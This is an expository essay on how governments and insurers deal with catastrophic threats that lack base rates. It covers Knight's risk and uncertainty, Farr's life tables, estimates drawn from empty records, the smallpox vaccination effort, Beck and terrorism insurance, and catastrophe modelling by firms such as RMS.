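# Preparedness and Risk Assessment as Ways of Governing Threats That Cannot Be Calculated

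## Base rates, insurance and the actuarial way of governing risk

Risk assessment and preparedness are two ways of deciding what to do about a danger. To assess risk the way insurers do, officials count how often a harmful event has happened, estimate how often it will happen again, and spend money where the estimate justifies it. Preparedness means building the ability to withstand and respond to an event, whatever its probability. Pension funds, fire insurers and most public health departments rely on counting past events. Planners have few or no past events to count when they worry about a nuclear attack, an act of bioterrorism, a new strain of influenza or, more recently, AI helping someone start a pandemic.

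In *A Dearth of Numbers*, Andrew Lakoff, who teaches sociology and anthropology at the University of Southern California, asks how experts respond to a threat that could be catastrophic but whose probability nobody can calculate. He had in mind the dispute over the 2009 influenza pandemic, when governments ordered vaccine before anyone knew how deadly the virus was. The question also applies to many threats other than influenza, and Lakoff has pursued much of it with Stephen Collier of the University of California, Berkeley.

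In *Biosecurity Interventions*, Collier and Lakoff study experts through a method they call second-order observation. A first-order actor, such as a health official facing an outbreak, wants to fix the problem. A second-order observer studies how the official comes to see it as a certain kind of problem, which techniques the official uses to measure it, and what makes a given response look reasonable. Collier and Lakoff therefore make no claim about how urgent any biological threat is, and they neither propose a plan for better health security nor denounce it wholesale.

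These writers explain why well-informed people can look at the same threat and talk past each other, but not whether a government was right to fear smallpox in 2002. They argue that some disputes that look technical are really about whose losses count and who should bear them, which technical expertise can't settle. That is an empirical claim about how particular disputes went, and it can be wrong.

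### Governing a population by its rates

A rationality of government is a regular way of defining a problem, producing knowledge about it and justifying action on it. The idea comes from the work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose 1977–78 lectures traced how European states came to govern populations as well as territories. Disease is the clearest case. People had long understood an epidemic as a misfortune that struck a community from outside. According to Collier and Lakoff's summary of the history, public health reformers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries began to trace disease to the way people lived, including their water, housing, sanitation and movement from place to place. Their evidence was statistics on how many people fell ill, how badly and where, across a whole population and over many years.

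Foucault's own example was inoculation, which protected most people and harmed a few. From the early nineteenth century, officials judged it by comparing the probability of an outbreak with the probability of harm from the procedure. This reasoning has all the parts of a rationality, since the problem is a rate of illness in a population, the knowledge comes from records, and the justification is that one probable harm is smaller than another. Officials could reason this way without knowing which child inoculation would hurt. Foucault called such arrangements mechanisms of security and distinguished them from discipline, which works on the conduct of individuals.

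All of this depends on the disease recurring often enough to count. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) gave the standard account of what happens when events don't. He reserved the word "risk" for situations in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for situations in which they don't, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group.

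Knight's examples make the difference easier to see. Anyone can work out the chance of a six on a fair die without throwing it. Nobody can work out from first principles how many buildings in a town will burn next year, so somebody has to tabulate the fires. A manufacturer wondering whether to enlarge a factory has neither resource. The manufacturer does some figuring and arrives at an estimate, and may even attach odds to the estimate, but there is no stock of sufficiently similar decisions against which to check those odds. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat such odds as an objective probability, while admitting that people act on them all the time. (Whether odds of this sort, now usually called subjective probabilities, can still be good enough to govern by is a long argument of its own.)

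Knight saw all gradations between a homogeneous class of fire hazards and a unique exercise of judgment, though people often quote him as if he divided the world neatly in two. He held that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so we can always form a class by accepting a looser idea of similarity. This matters for rare disasters because their base rates depend on the class chosen. A base rate is how often an event of a given kind has happened in a known number of cases or years, and someone has to choose the kind before counting. The base rate for influenza pandemics differs from the base rate for all pandemics, and both differ from the one a bioterrorism planner would want, which is the base rate for pandemics that somebody started on purpose.

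A badly chosen reference class gives a precise but misleading answer. Knight borrows an example from the statistics textbooks of the day, in which American soldiers in the Philippines died at a lower rate than the general population of the United States. This did not show that the Philippines was a healthy place, because the general population included infants, the old and the sick, and the army did not.

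### From records to a rate

The table that William Farr made in the 1840s shows most clearly how actuarial reasoning works. Farr, a doctor, was the statistician of Britain's General Register Office from 1839 to 1879, according to Theerman's *Calculating Lifetimes*. The office had opened in 1837 to register births, marriages and deaths for the whole country, taking over this job from the parishes.

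Life insurers already had mortality tables, but poor ones. In *The laws of vitality*, Woods describes the two they had by 1815, Richard Price's for Northampton and Joshua Milne's for Carlisle. The actuary T. R. Edmonds calculated that life expectancy at birth was about 24 years on the Northampton figures and about 39 on the Carlisle ones. Some of that gap may have been a real difference between the towns, but Price's table very probably overstated mortality by a wide margin. Milne had careful surveys of both the ages at which people died and the number of people alive at each age. Calculating a mortality rate requires both, and burial records supply only the deaths.

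Farr could fill in both halves for all of England and Wales. The census of June 1841 gave the number of living people at each age, and civil registration gave the deaths of that year. The construction went roughly like this:

1. Farr scaled the census count forward by about three and a half weeks, using the growth of the population since 1831, to get the number alive at the middle of the year.
2. Dividing the year's deaths in an age group by that number gave the group's death rate, M.
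3. If deaths fall evenly through the year, half of the year's dead have already gone by midsummer. The number alive at the start of the year is therefore the midsummer number plus half the deaths, and the probability of dying within the year is q = M / (1 + M/2).
4. Starting from a round number of births, Farr could then take away those who die in the first year, apply the next year's probability to those who remain, and carry on until nobody was left.

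Mortality followed a strikingly regular pattern, falling until the ages of 10 to 15, rising slowly from 15 to 55, and then more than doubling every ten years. Farr also did some tidying. Women of 25 to 29 seemed to die at a higher rate than women of 30 to 34, which Farr attributed to people misreporting their ages. To get from five-year groups to single years of age, Farr imposed a mathematical curve that Edmonds had proposed. Even this model case of counting therefore relied partly on theory, but the data covered millions of people, so a reader could have seen if the curve fitted badly.

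Farr used the table to make a famous forecast. In a passage quoted by Lakoff, Farr admitted to knowing little about the "calms or tempests" awaiting the next generation of Europeans, but had little doubt that about 9,000 of them would be alive at the census of 1921. Farr's tables start from 100,000 births, so the forecast gives a child born in 1841 about a 9 per cent chance of reaching eighty. It is a remarkable forecast to be able to make about eighty years that turned out to include the First World War and the influenza of 1918, though it could not show whether any particular child would survive them.

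Farr's table combines the death rates of people of different ages in 1841 and treats them as the life of one generation, so its forecast holds only if the death rate at each age stays constant. In Massachusetts, the rates changed. Theerman reports that the life expectancy of a newborn boy there rose from 38 years in 1850 to 48 in 1900, while the age a twenty-year-old could expect to reach fell from 62 to 61. Theerman credits public health more than medicine for the infants' gain. Farr would have welcomed such gains, since he hoped nations would compete over life expectancy as they did over military victories, but each gain makes older tables less accurate.

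### From a rate to a decision

Once the rate of a loss is known, the expected loss can be calculated by multiplying its probability by its average cost. In a hypothetical region with 100,000 similar houses, records show 200 serious fires a year, each costing $50,000 on average. The yearly probability of a serious fire is 200 divided by 100,000, or 0.2 per cent per house. The expected loss is therefore 0.002 × $50,000 = $100 per house per year.

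An owner loses either nothing or $50,000, so the expected loss of $100 is rather abstract for somebody with one house. For an insurer who covers all the houses, it is close to the amount actually paid out per house each year. If the fires are independent of one another, their yearly number will usually fall between about 170 and 230, so the insurer can charge each owner $100 plus expenses and stay solvent. Knight calls this consolidation and gives the example of champagne-making. Nobody can tell which bottles will burst, but a steady proportion burst every year, so the maker adds the loss to the price.

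A government can use the same expected-loss figure to choose between policies. If the expected loss is $100 per house, an inspection scheme that prevents a tenth of the fires saves $10 per house. The scheme is worth having if it costs $5 per house, but not if it costs $15. Officials can also use fire rates to decide where to inspect first, since the same inspector brings twice the benefit in a district with twice the rate. Public health officials use differences in rates between groups in the same way, though their aim is to reduce illness and death in the population rather than to stay solvent.

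This kind of calculation also has a political benefit. Lakoff, drawing on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, points out that it makes a decision legitimate whether or not the hazard occurs. An official who relied on good records when paying for inspectors can defend the expense after a year without fires, because the decision was based on a rate of fires, which one quiet year doesn't refute. Lakoff sees the same style of calculation spreading from public health to industrial accidents and retirement pensions.

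The fire example worked because the houses were numerous, similar, and unlikely to burn together. The last condition can fail because, as Knight noticed, a fire once started is likely to spread, so that losses come in groups. If all 100,000 houses stood wall to wall and the danger was a single blaze that destroyed every one of them, with a probability of 0.2 per cent a year, the expected loss would still be $100 per house. The insurer would collect about $10 million a year but, about once in five hundred years, owe $5 billion. Insuring many houses does not even out losses that all happen at once. A pandemic is much more like the single blaze than like scattered fires.

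### What fifty empty years can show

Base rates are hardest to estimate for events that have never happened. An empty record does not mean that the rate is zero, but it can be used to calculate how far above zero the rate could plausibly be.

Let p be the probability that the event happens in any one year, and suppose that p is the same every year and that the years are independent. The chance of T years in a row without the event is (1 − p)^T. A large p makes a long empty run unlikely, so an empty run is evidence against large values of p. The conventional 95 per cent upper bound is the value at which the empty run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

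(1 − p)^T = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives T × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/T.

After fifty years without an event, the upper bound on its annual probability is 3/50, or 6 per cent (5.8 per cent without the approximation). The record sets no lower limit above zero, because an impossible event would also be absent for fifty years. For an event that would kill ten million people, the expected toll could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 600,000 deaths a year. The table gives some values in between.

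| Yearly probability | Chance of fifty empty years | Expected deaths per year, if the event kills ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 100,000 |
| 6 in 100 | 4.5% | 600,000 |

The record provides very little evidence for choosing among the first three rows. Fifty quiet years would be unsurprising whether the yearly probability was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, yet the expected tolls differ by a factor of a hundred.

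Suppose a programme would cost $1 billion a year and prevent a tenth of the deaths. At the top of the range, it would save 60,000 lives a year in expectation, for about $17,000 each, which would make it among the most cost-effective programmes in public health. At 1 in 10,000, it would save 100 lives a year for $10 million each, and a health minister could easily find a better use for the money. Further down the range, it would be a waste. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends so heavily on which estimate is used that it can't settle whether the minister should fund the programme.

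Waiting for more data would not help much either. Bringing the upper bound down to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 years without the event. If the event does occur once in the fifty years, the minister learns from a disaster that it is possible, but a 95 per cent interval for the yearly rate still runs from roughly 0.05 per cent to 11 per cent.

Insurers make up for short records by pooling many cases. They can learn a great deal about car crashes from a single year because there are so many cars. Fifty years of records from each of sixty countries would count as 3,000 years of experience with pandemics only if a pandemic in one country were independent of pandemics in the others. Pandemics by definition spread between countries, so for a worldwide pandemic the sixty records amount to only fifty years of experience.

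The derivation also assumed that p stays constant, but new technology can change it. Suppose that a new technique spread five years ago and made the event much easier to cause. Forty-five of the fifty empty years were then recorded under conditions that no longer hold. The remaining five give an upper bound of about 45 per cent a year, which is almost no bound (the 3/T shortcut breaks down for such short runs). Past records can make a risk look too low, as here, or too high, as with the infants of Massachusetts. Nobody can tell from an empty record whether the rate has changed, since the years before and after the change look the same. An argument that the rate has risen therefore has to rest on knowledge of the technique and of the people who might use it.

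### A committee with nothing to weigh

American officials faced these problems in 2002 and 2003, when the government set out to vaccinate up to ten million emergency and health workers against smallpox. A simulated attack the year before had convinced officials that the country was highly vulnerable, and before the invasion of Iraq, White House security staff feared that Iraq might retaliate with the virus. But the vaccine itself could kill. Collier and Lakoff, drawing on research by Dale Rose, describe what happened to the expert committee that had to advise the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

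Its members were trained, much like Foucault's inoculators, to weigh the risk of a disease against the risk of a vaccine. Suppose, for illustration, that the vaccine killed one person in a million, and that vaccinating ten million people would save a thousand lives if an attack came. Vaccination would then kill ten people, and the programme could be expected to save more lives than it took only if the chance of an attack were above 1 per cent. But the likelihood of an attack was unknown, so the committee could not tell whether it exceeded such a threshold and could not produce a credible recommendation. Many hospital staff were sceptical about the threat, and some were unwilling to be drafted into national security work. Staff declined to take a known risk for an unknown benefit, and the programme faltered.

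Collier and Lakoff acknowledge that theirs is not the usual explanation; others blame poor execution, or health workers who misjudged the danger. These explanations are compatible, and a better-run campaign might well have vaccinated more people. But saying that the workers misjudged the danger implies that somebody had judged it correctly, and it is hard to see who could have, since the security officials' reasons for worrying about smallpox did not include a base rate.

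### Beck, the insurers and September 11

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck built a theory of modern society on cases like this one. Sørensen (2018), in *Ulrich Beck*, notes that most risk research treats risk as something statistics can measure and insurance can therefore cover, whereas Beck focused on risks that nobody can calculate and so nobody can insure. In *Risk Society* (1986) and later work, he described these as dangers that modern institutions themselves produce. *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties* distinguishes these "manufactured uncertainties" from two older kinds of trouble: natural disasters, which people could attribute to God or nature, and ordinary risks, which actuaries could price and money could compensate for. Manufactured uncertainties depend on human decisions, and according to Beck, they are what people now fight about.

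*Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006) describes ecological and financial dangers as side effects of other activities. Terrorist attacks, by contrast, are deliberate, so intent replaces chance and accident. For an actuary, this is a worse problem than a short record. Installing a sprinkler in one house does not make a fire next door more likely, but an attacker may well choose a target because another has become harder to attack. The past frequency of attacks on a target therefore partly reflects what defenders were doing at the time.

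The attacks of September 11, 2001 tested Beck's claim about insurance. Liedtke's *Insurance and September 11* put the likely cost to insurers worldwide at about $40–50 billion, which made the attacks the most expensive event in the industry's history, ahead of Hurricane Andrew. If Beck was right, insurers should have been unable to cope with a loss of this kind.

Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, studied how the American insurance industry and government dealt with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They found that insurance compensated the losses reasonably well, despite some difficulties. Insurers and the government, which acted as the ultimate manager of the risk, then rearranged the market so that terrorism cover continued in many settings. Ericson and Doyle argue that these findings challenge much of what Beck says about catastrophe and insurability.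 Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, had already described how reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, worked with the capital markets on new ways to finance catastrophes that were supposedly uninsurable.

The details support Beck more than that suggests. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2005) report in *Terrorism Insurance 2005* that after the attacks insurers themselves argued that large-scale terrorism was too uncertain for the private sector to insure alone. In October 2001 an industry body asked every state for permission to write exclusions into policies. Some cover remained on sale, but in one case that Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan cite, insurers would offer only $150 million of it, for $6.9 million a year. At that price, leaving aside expenses and investment income, an insurer would break even if it paid out the full sum once every 22 years. The insurers may have thought an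 attack that likely, but more plausibly they were charging heavily because they did not know how likely it was, and a buyer could not tell which. Ericson and Doyle themselves stress that the system was fragile, and that insurers' decisions about uncertainty can produce windfall profits or ruinous losses and leave some people without cover.

The market kept going largely because of the state. According to Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan's *Policy watch* (2004), the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002 set up a national programme of up to $100 billion in commercial cover, with the federal government and insurers sharing losses. Its initial term was three years. In a later article, Bougen complains that both Beck's followers and researchers who study the industry, including Ericson and Doyle, pay too little attention to the legislators who made these arrangements.

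Beck was largely wrong about insurability, if an arrangement backed by the Treasury counts as insurance. But the argument conflates being able to insure a risk with knowing its probability, which Knight had kept apart eighty years before. Knight knew that the underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure a coronation against postponement, or guarantee the weather in a place with no weather records, on what was close to guesswork. They made this profitable by estimating cautiously and taking on many unrelated ventures, so that good and bad guesses offset each other. Insurers can therefore offer cover without a base rate, and the fact that they offer it is no evidence that anybody has found one. Ericson and Doyle show that Americans could still buy terrorism cover after 2001, but not that anybody had learned how probable an attack was, and on that point Beck's claim holds up quite well.

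Lloyd's method is also limited by the size of a single loss. A postponed coronation will not bankrupt underwriters who also insured the weather. But Global Finance's *Terrorism Insurance / Holes in the Safety Net*, citing an OECD study, reported that insurers generally regarded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as uninsurable for the time being, because of the possible magnitude, spread and persistence of the damage, and excluded them from most cover. Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, places preparedness at this point, where threats "reach the limits of a rationality of insurance". Insurers who still wanted a figure could use a model from the firm RMS, which estimated the losses from thirty imagined attacks. Such estimates do not come from counting, and Collier (2008), in *Enacting catastrophe*, calls this kind of knowledge enactment.

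## Enactment: learning about a catastrophe by acting it out or modelling it

Enactment is Collier's term for knowledge that people gain by acting out or modelling an event that has not happened. Officials might spend a day pretending that a bomb has hit their city, while insurers buy calculations. None of the attacks in the RMS model had happened, but an insurer could use it to estimate how many buildings would fall in each one, how many people would be inside and what the claims would come to.

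Collier contrasts enactment with statistical and archival knowledge, such as Farr's life table. Farr counted deaths that clerks had already registered, whereas someone who enacts a catastrophe invents an event, places it in a real location and works out what it would do to the people and buildings there now. A planner can learn the consequences of an attack in some detail this way, even with no idea how likely the attack is.

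Collier presents enactment as a new form of knowledge about collective life, fundamentally different from social statistics. In answer to Beck, he argues that the assessments experts make when actuarial tables fail are not merely idiosyncratic or subjective. A historian can trace how experts put them together, much as one can for the life table. Collier does this through three episodes in which American experts had to reason openly about how likely a catastrophe was and what it would do.

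### A bomb on an American city

American civil defence planners in the late 1940s had no attack at home to study, because the United States had come through the Second World War without the occupation, invasion or bombing that other countries suffered. According to *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (Oakes, 1993), strategists were already planning how to mobilise the public for a third world war within months of Japan's surrender. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were no use for estimating how likely a Soviet attack was, since there had been only two bombings and the Americans had carried them out. But each bomb struck tens of thousands of people and buildings at a wide range of distances from the explosion, so they supplied plenty of data on how damage falls off with distance.

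A planner can apply those data to an American city without estimating the probability of war. The planner chooses a bomb, a point for it to explode over and an hour of the day, then draws rings on the map at the distances where damage in Japan dropped from one grade to the next. Suppose that at noon 40,000 people are in the inner ring, 120,000 in the middle one and 200,000 in the outer one, and that the death rates for the rings are 75, 25 and 2 per cent. The estimate is 30,000 + 30,000 + 4,000 = 64,000 deaths. At midnight, with the offices empty and only 10,000 people in the inner ring, it falls to 41,500. The planner can also use the rings to list which hospitals, fire stations and bridges would be destroyed and decide where the city needs others.

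A popular version appeared in 1950 in the magazine *Collier's*, where the journalist John Lear described an atomic attack on New York. According to a book excerpt published by Bunk, a history website, Lear's team estimated the dead and injured by combining New York census figures with the Atomic Energy Commission's data on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By then the government was planning on a similar scale. The National Security Resources Board's *United States Civil Defense* (1950), a plan sent to President Truman that September, called for hundreds of thousands of people, most of them volunteers. *Distributed preparedness* (Collier and Lakoff, 2008) traces to this period a habit of treating the whole country as a set of possible targets.

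But the planners chose the attack, and could choose one that suited them. Oakes argues that officials shaped the imagined war so that Americans would believe they could survive it. In the ring example, assuming a smaller bomb or an hour's warning would make the attack look survivable without any error in the arithmetic. Enactment is weaker than counting in this respect, since Farr could not choose which infants had died in 1841.

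Other people can expose this weakness by changing the bomb assumed in the calculation and doing it again. The hydrogen bomb forced such a recalculation. According to an essay in the magazine Limn, experts testified to a committee of the House of Representatives in the mid-1950s that thermonuclear weapons required a radical change in existing ideas of preparedness. Planners of that decade also began using digital computers to model the effects of nuclear war.

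### Storms that never made landfall

Records of floods, hurricanes and earthquakes are usually too short to set an insurance premium for a particular building. This problem became pressing in the 1960s, when American policymakers took up insurance as a way of reducing flood losses, a history examined in *Neoliberalism and Natural Disaster* (Collier, 2014). A fair premium for a house on a flood plain depends on how often water will reach it and how much the damage will cost. Even if the house is ten years old and has never flooded, an engineer can work out how high the river rises in a flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, how far that is above the living-room floor, and how much damage each foot of water does.

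In the same decade Don Friedman, research director at the Travelers insurance company, proposed using computer simulation to fill the gaps in what insurers knew about natural disasters. Karen Clark, who founded the first catastrophe-modelling firm, took the idea further in the 1980s. She described each hurricane in the short American record by a few measurements, such as its central pressure, the radius of its strongest winds, its forward speed and its direction. A computer then drew values at random from the historical range of each measurement and combined them into tens of thousands of plausible storms that had never occurred.

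Simulation adds information about the damage hurricanes could do, but not about how often they strike. Suppose that ten hurricanes hit a stretch of coast in a century. By recombining them, a modeller can estimate the damage to a town that all ten missed, which is very useful to anyone insuring the town. But the observed rate is still ten a century, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about five to eighteen. Simulating ten thousand more storms does not narrow that range. Hurricane modellers therefore enact the consequences of storms but estimate their frequency by counting past ones, and they rely on that frequency staying the same.

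In 1992 Hurricane Andrew bankrupted eleven Florida insurers that had underestimated their exposure. Clark's firm had put the damage at about $13 billion, close to what the storm cost, and insurers who had ignored the models began to buy them. After the violent hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, RMS concluded that the long-run average no longer described a warming climate and brought in three climatologists, who agreed on a figure for hurricane activity over the next five years. The new figure implied much higher premiums along the Gulf and Atlantic coasts. Homeowners and consumer groups protested, and regulators refused to let insurers use it. The critics had accepted models that simulated tens of thousands of storms but objected when experts changed how often the storms occurred, though the dispute was at least as much about who would pay.

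### The parts of a catastrophe model

Catastrophe models for earthquakes, hurricanes and terrorism have the same basic parts: a set of imagined events, a map of the people and property exposed to them, a function that converts the force of an event into damage, and a way of adding up the damage as a loss. The table shows these parts for terrorism.

| Part | Contents | Mostly data | Mostly judgement |
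|---|---|---|---|
| Event set | Kinds of attack, matched with targets | Known weapons, past plots | Which attacks to include, and how likely each one is |
| Exposure | Buildings and people near each target | Property records, censuses | Who will be there at the time |
| Damage function | Share of buildings destroyed, or of people killed, at each distance | Engineering tests, past explosions | Effects of weapons that nobody has used on a city |
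| Loss | Deaths, or dollars and who owes them | Insurance contracts, compensation law | Which costs to leave out |

RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, a paper for the debate over whether to renew the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act beyond 2014, describes the firm's simulations of more than 90,000 large attacks on 9,800 targets around the world. The simulations used 35 types of attack, from 600-pound car bombs to ten-ton truck bombs and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Those targets and attack types make 343,000 possible pairs, so the simulations can cover only about a quarter of them, and someone at RMS decided which to include.

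RMS's estimates of who is exposed also depend on how it expects terrorists to behave. It assumes that they strike when buildings are fullest, but that earthquakes come at any hour. This is sensible, since terrorists can choose the time, but it raises the modelled casualties and no property register could confirm it. The damage function is best supported for ordinary explosives. RMS acknowledges that damage from chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological attacks is harder to estimate and far more severe. The largest losses in the model therefore come from the attacks with the least data, and several of the simulated attacks cause insured losses approaching the entire surplus of the American insurance industry.

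Calculating the payment for a given amount of damage mostly means reading contracts, and it requires no knowledge of terrorists. Under the Act as it then stood, an insurer hit by a large enough attack paid losses up to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums, and the government paid 85 per cent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $600 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and 15 per cent of the remaining $400 million, or $260 million in all. The government would pay the other $340 million.

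A sceptic can dispute one part of a catastrophe model and keep the rest, for example by accepting the map of buildings, rejecting the ten-ton bomb and seeing how much of the loss remains. This is a good reason to take Collier's side against the charge that modelling is merely subjective. *The ‘Becoming’ Insurable of Terrorism Risk in the US* describes members of Congress imagining a catastrophe without a model. In November 2001 they pictured an economy in which companies could not insure their assets against terrorism, and one member called insurance the glue holding the economy together. A sceptic could do little with that picture except agree or disagree.

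### Three attacks and one budget

Collier's third case is the proposal to use terrorism risk assessment in distributing federal money. Woo (2005), a catastrophe expert at RMS, presented the modellers' argument to Congress in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*. Woo wrote that both insurers and officials had driven the field forward since 2001, the officials because they needed to spend a limited homeland security budget where it would protect the most people. Woo added that the White House budget office needed risk assessments to weigh the costs and benefits of proposed terrorism rules.

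A budget office has to compare attacks, which requires probabilities as well as consequences. The figures below are invented.

| Attack | Modelled deaths | Assumed yearly probability | Expected deaths per year | Expected deaths if the pathogen's probability is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a pathogen | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| Chemical attack | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 20 |
| Truck bomb | 500 | 5% | 25 | 25 |

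The pathogen ranks first by modelled deaths and the truck bomb ranks last. Multiplying deaths by probability reverses the order. The pathogen returns to first place if its probability is above 0.25 per cent instead of the assumed 0.1 per cent, and at 1 per cent it leads by a wide margin.

An office that divided $100 million in proportion to expected deaths would give $18 million to defence against the pathogen in the original case and $69 million after the change. (This rule is crude, since what matters is how many deaths each extra dollar prevents.) The historical record is little help in choosing between the two budgets, because fifty years without a pathogen attack would be unsurprising at either probability. The record is most informative about the truck bomb, the attack that kills the fewest people. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of fifty years without one is only 8 per cent, so such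 a gap would be some reason to lower the estimate.

A hospital planner can ignore much of this, because a pathogen release would produce the same number of casualties, needing the same number of beds, whether its probability is 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. The probability matters again when the planner has to choose between beds for the pathogen and burns units for the bomb, but at least the planner knows what each would require.

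RMS's results show how much such a model could change the distribution of money. New York accounts for 41 per cent of the modelled average yearly loss from terrorism in the United States, Chicago for 15 per cent, and everywhere outside five big metropolitan areas for 24 per cent. Dividing $1 billion according to these shares would give New York $410 million, compared with about $60 million for the New York area if the money were divided by population.

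However, RMS built the figures for insurers, and the losses it counts are damage to buildings and contents, interrupted business and compensation for injured workers. A bomb on a commuter train might kill hundreds of people but cause little property damage. A government that wanted to use an insurer's model to protect the public would first need to change the part that estimates losses.

### How modellers decide what is likely

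Woo assumes that terrorists are rational in the sense used in game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does. In this sense, people are rational if they choose consistently in pursuit of their goals, even if they don't want money or share anyone else's values. Woo takes the terrorists' goal to be causing the greatest loss with an acceptable chance of success. They will therefore avoid a well-guarded target if an easier one will serve.

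Woo supports this with cases. After the bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, special forces played terrorists to find weak points in embassy security, and the government spent several hundred million dollars on reinforcing or moving buildings. In November 2003 terrorists who had scouted the American mission in Istanbul bombed the British consulate and the local headquarters of the bank HSBC instead. In March 2004 terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. That July the authorities found that a Pakistani computer engineer had detailed Al Qaeda surveillance of financial buildings in New York and Washington, with notes on their security and structural weaknesses. Woo was struck by how closely this resembled the way risk analysts rank their own lists of targets. These analysts enact the attacker's planning as well as the attack.

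The cases make target substitution believable, but they don't show how often attacks happen overall. For that, RMS still relied on an archive, the records of court cases. In the decade after September 11, thirty major plots in the United States led to convictions. RMS uses the court records as its baseline for counting plots and adds the occasional one that the authorities failed to stop. Before the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, it knew of only three such failures: the bombs hidden in a shoe, in underpants and in a car in Times Square. All three malfunctioned. RMS calculated how many attacks the decade's plots could have produced, allowing for near misses, and the result closely matched the frequency in its model.

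RMS also reasons that large plots are harder to keep secret, because each extra member might be overheard or talk. For example, if each member independently has a 20 per cent chance of giving the plot away, a plot of two people has a 64 per cent chance (0.8²) of staying hidden, and a plot of ten has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰). On the same assumption, the nineteen hijackers of September 11 would have had a chance of about 1.4 per cent. They may have been very lucky, but more likely the authorities were much less watchful in 2001, in which case the estimate holds only while the authorities stay watchful. RMS accepts this dependence and describes terrorism insurance as insurance against the failure of counter-terrorism.

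This is better evidence than one might expect for an event that supposedly has no base rate. It fits Collier's contrast less well, because the modellers enact the damage but count the plots. The contrast seems to describe the parts of a model better than whole models, since even Farr's table mixed counting with theory.

The court records cover some attacks much better than others. Most of the thirty plots involved explosives or guns, so they give a modeller some evidence about the 5 per cent assumed for the truck bomb but almost none about the 0.1 per cent assumed for the pathogen. RMS describes the modelled frequency of nuclear and biological attacks as extremely low. That may be right, but it rests on arguments about how hard such weapons are to make and how plots leak. RMS's claim that the frequency of attacks is "quite narrowly bounded" is plausible for terrorism as a whole, which mostly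 means bombs, but much weaker for the attacks that cause the greatest losses.

RMS publishes a measure of uncertainty, the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of yearly losses divided by their average. Its value is almost six, mostly because attacks are rare. For a single house with a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of a $50,000 fire, the coefficient is about 22, even if that probability is known exactly. A high coefficient shows that losses would vary a great deal from year to year if the model were right, but not how wrong the assumed probabilities might be.

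Target substitution also makes it harder to divide a budget, because the probabilities of attack depend partly on the spending decisions they are supposed to guide. If the government guards office towers because a model ranks them first, terrorists may turn to railway stations, and the ranking will be out of date. Woo expected better security at commercial buildings to shift the danger gradually from the commercial to the public sector, and pointed out that this would reduce insurers' risk. The shift is not clearly an improvement for a government, which is also responsible for the railway passengers.

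The timing of attacks also depends on the defenders. Four hurricanes struck Florida in 2004, and the first three gave officials no way to prevent the fourth. But a government tightens security after a major terrorist attack, so Woo rejects the usual assumption that events arrive at random and independently of one another. Woo instead models a contest in which each side adjusts to the other. This is more realistic than assuming a constant rate of attacks, but the modeller must estimate how quickly and how well a government will respond.

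### Insurers who distrust the models and use them anyway

*What's in a model?* (Cacciatori, Jarzabkowski and colleagues, 2019) draws on 106 interviews about terrorism models, conducted from 2016 to 2018 with insurers, reinsurers, brokers, modellers and governments in several countries. Almost none of the interviewees trusted the models, yet most of their organisations were building or using them. One interviewee called it "laughable" that a commercial firm believed it had a probability. Another mocked a modeller for simulating a ten-ton bomb attack on a famous skyscraper, since nobody could now assemble that much explosive unnoticed.

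They managed this by not using the probabilities for their most important decisions. An insurer needs to know the most it could lose if a bomb went off in a district where it covers many buildings, so that it can limit its policies there and hold enough capital to pay claims. A model can supply that figure without a probability, and one interviewee reported running many scenarios without attaching a probability to any of them. Insurers also used the models to compare places. They might not believe the modelled price for either of two postcodes, but they could accept that insurance should cost more in one than in the other, and roughly how much more.

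An insurer can use its exposure to set a price without an explicit estimate of the chance of an attack. Suppose that the worst bomb in a district would cost an insurer $200 million, and that investors want 5 per cent a year for leaving that much capital at risk. The insurer then has to collect about $10 million a year from its clients there. The investors' 5 per cent may well include a hunch about the chance of a bomb, but nobody has to write it down. The expensive policy that insurers offered after September 11 cost 4.6 per cent of the sum insured each year. That price may have reflected the cost of tying up capital more than anyone's belief about how often attacks would come.

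Collier distinguishes two ways of knowing about an event, counting and enactment. Preparedness and risk assessment are uses of this knowledge, and either kind of knowledge can serve either purpose. A fire brigade that sets its night shifts from ten years of call-outs is preparing on the basis of an archive, while a terrorism underwriter who multiplies a modelled loss by an assumed probability is assessing risk on the basis of an enactment. A common summary of Collier's argument instead pairs preparedness with enactment and risk assessment with statistics. *The myth of preparedness*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, describes preparedness as replacing archival knowledge of the past with knowledge from continual rehearsal, and Lakoff's contrast between preparedness and insurance can be read the same way. This summary fits poorly with two of Collier's three cases of enactment, which concern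 insurers and budget offices, because both assess risk.

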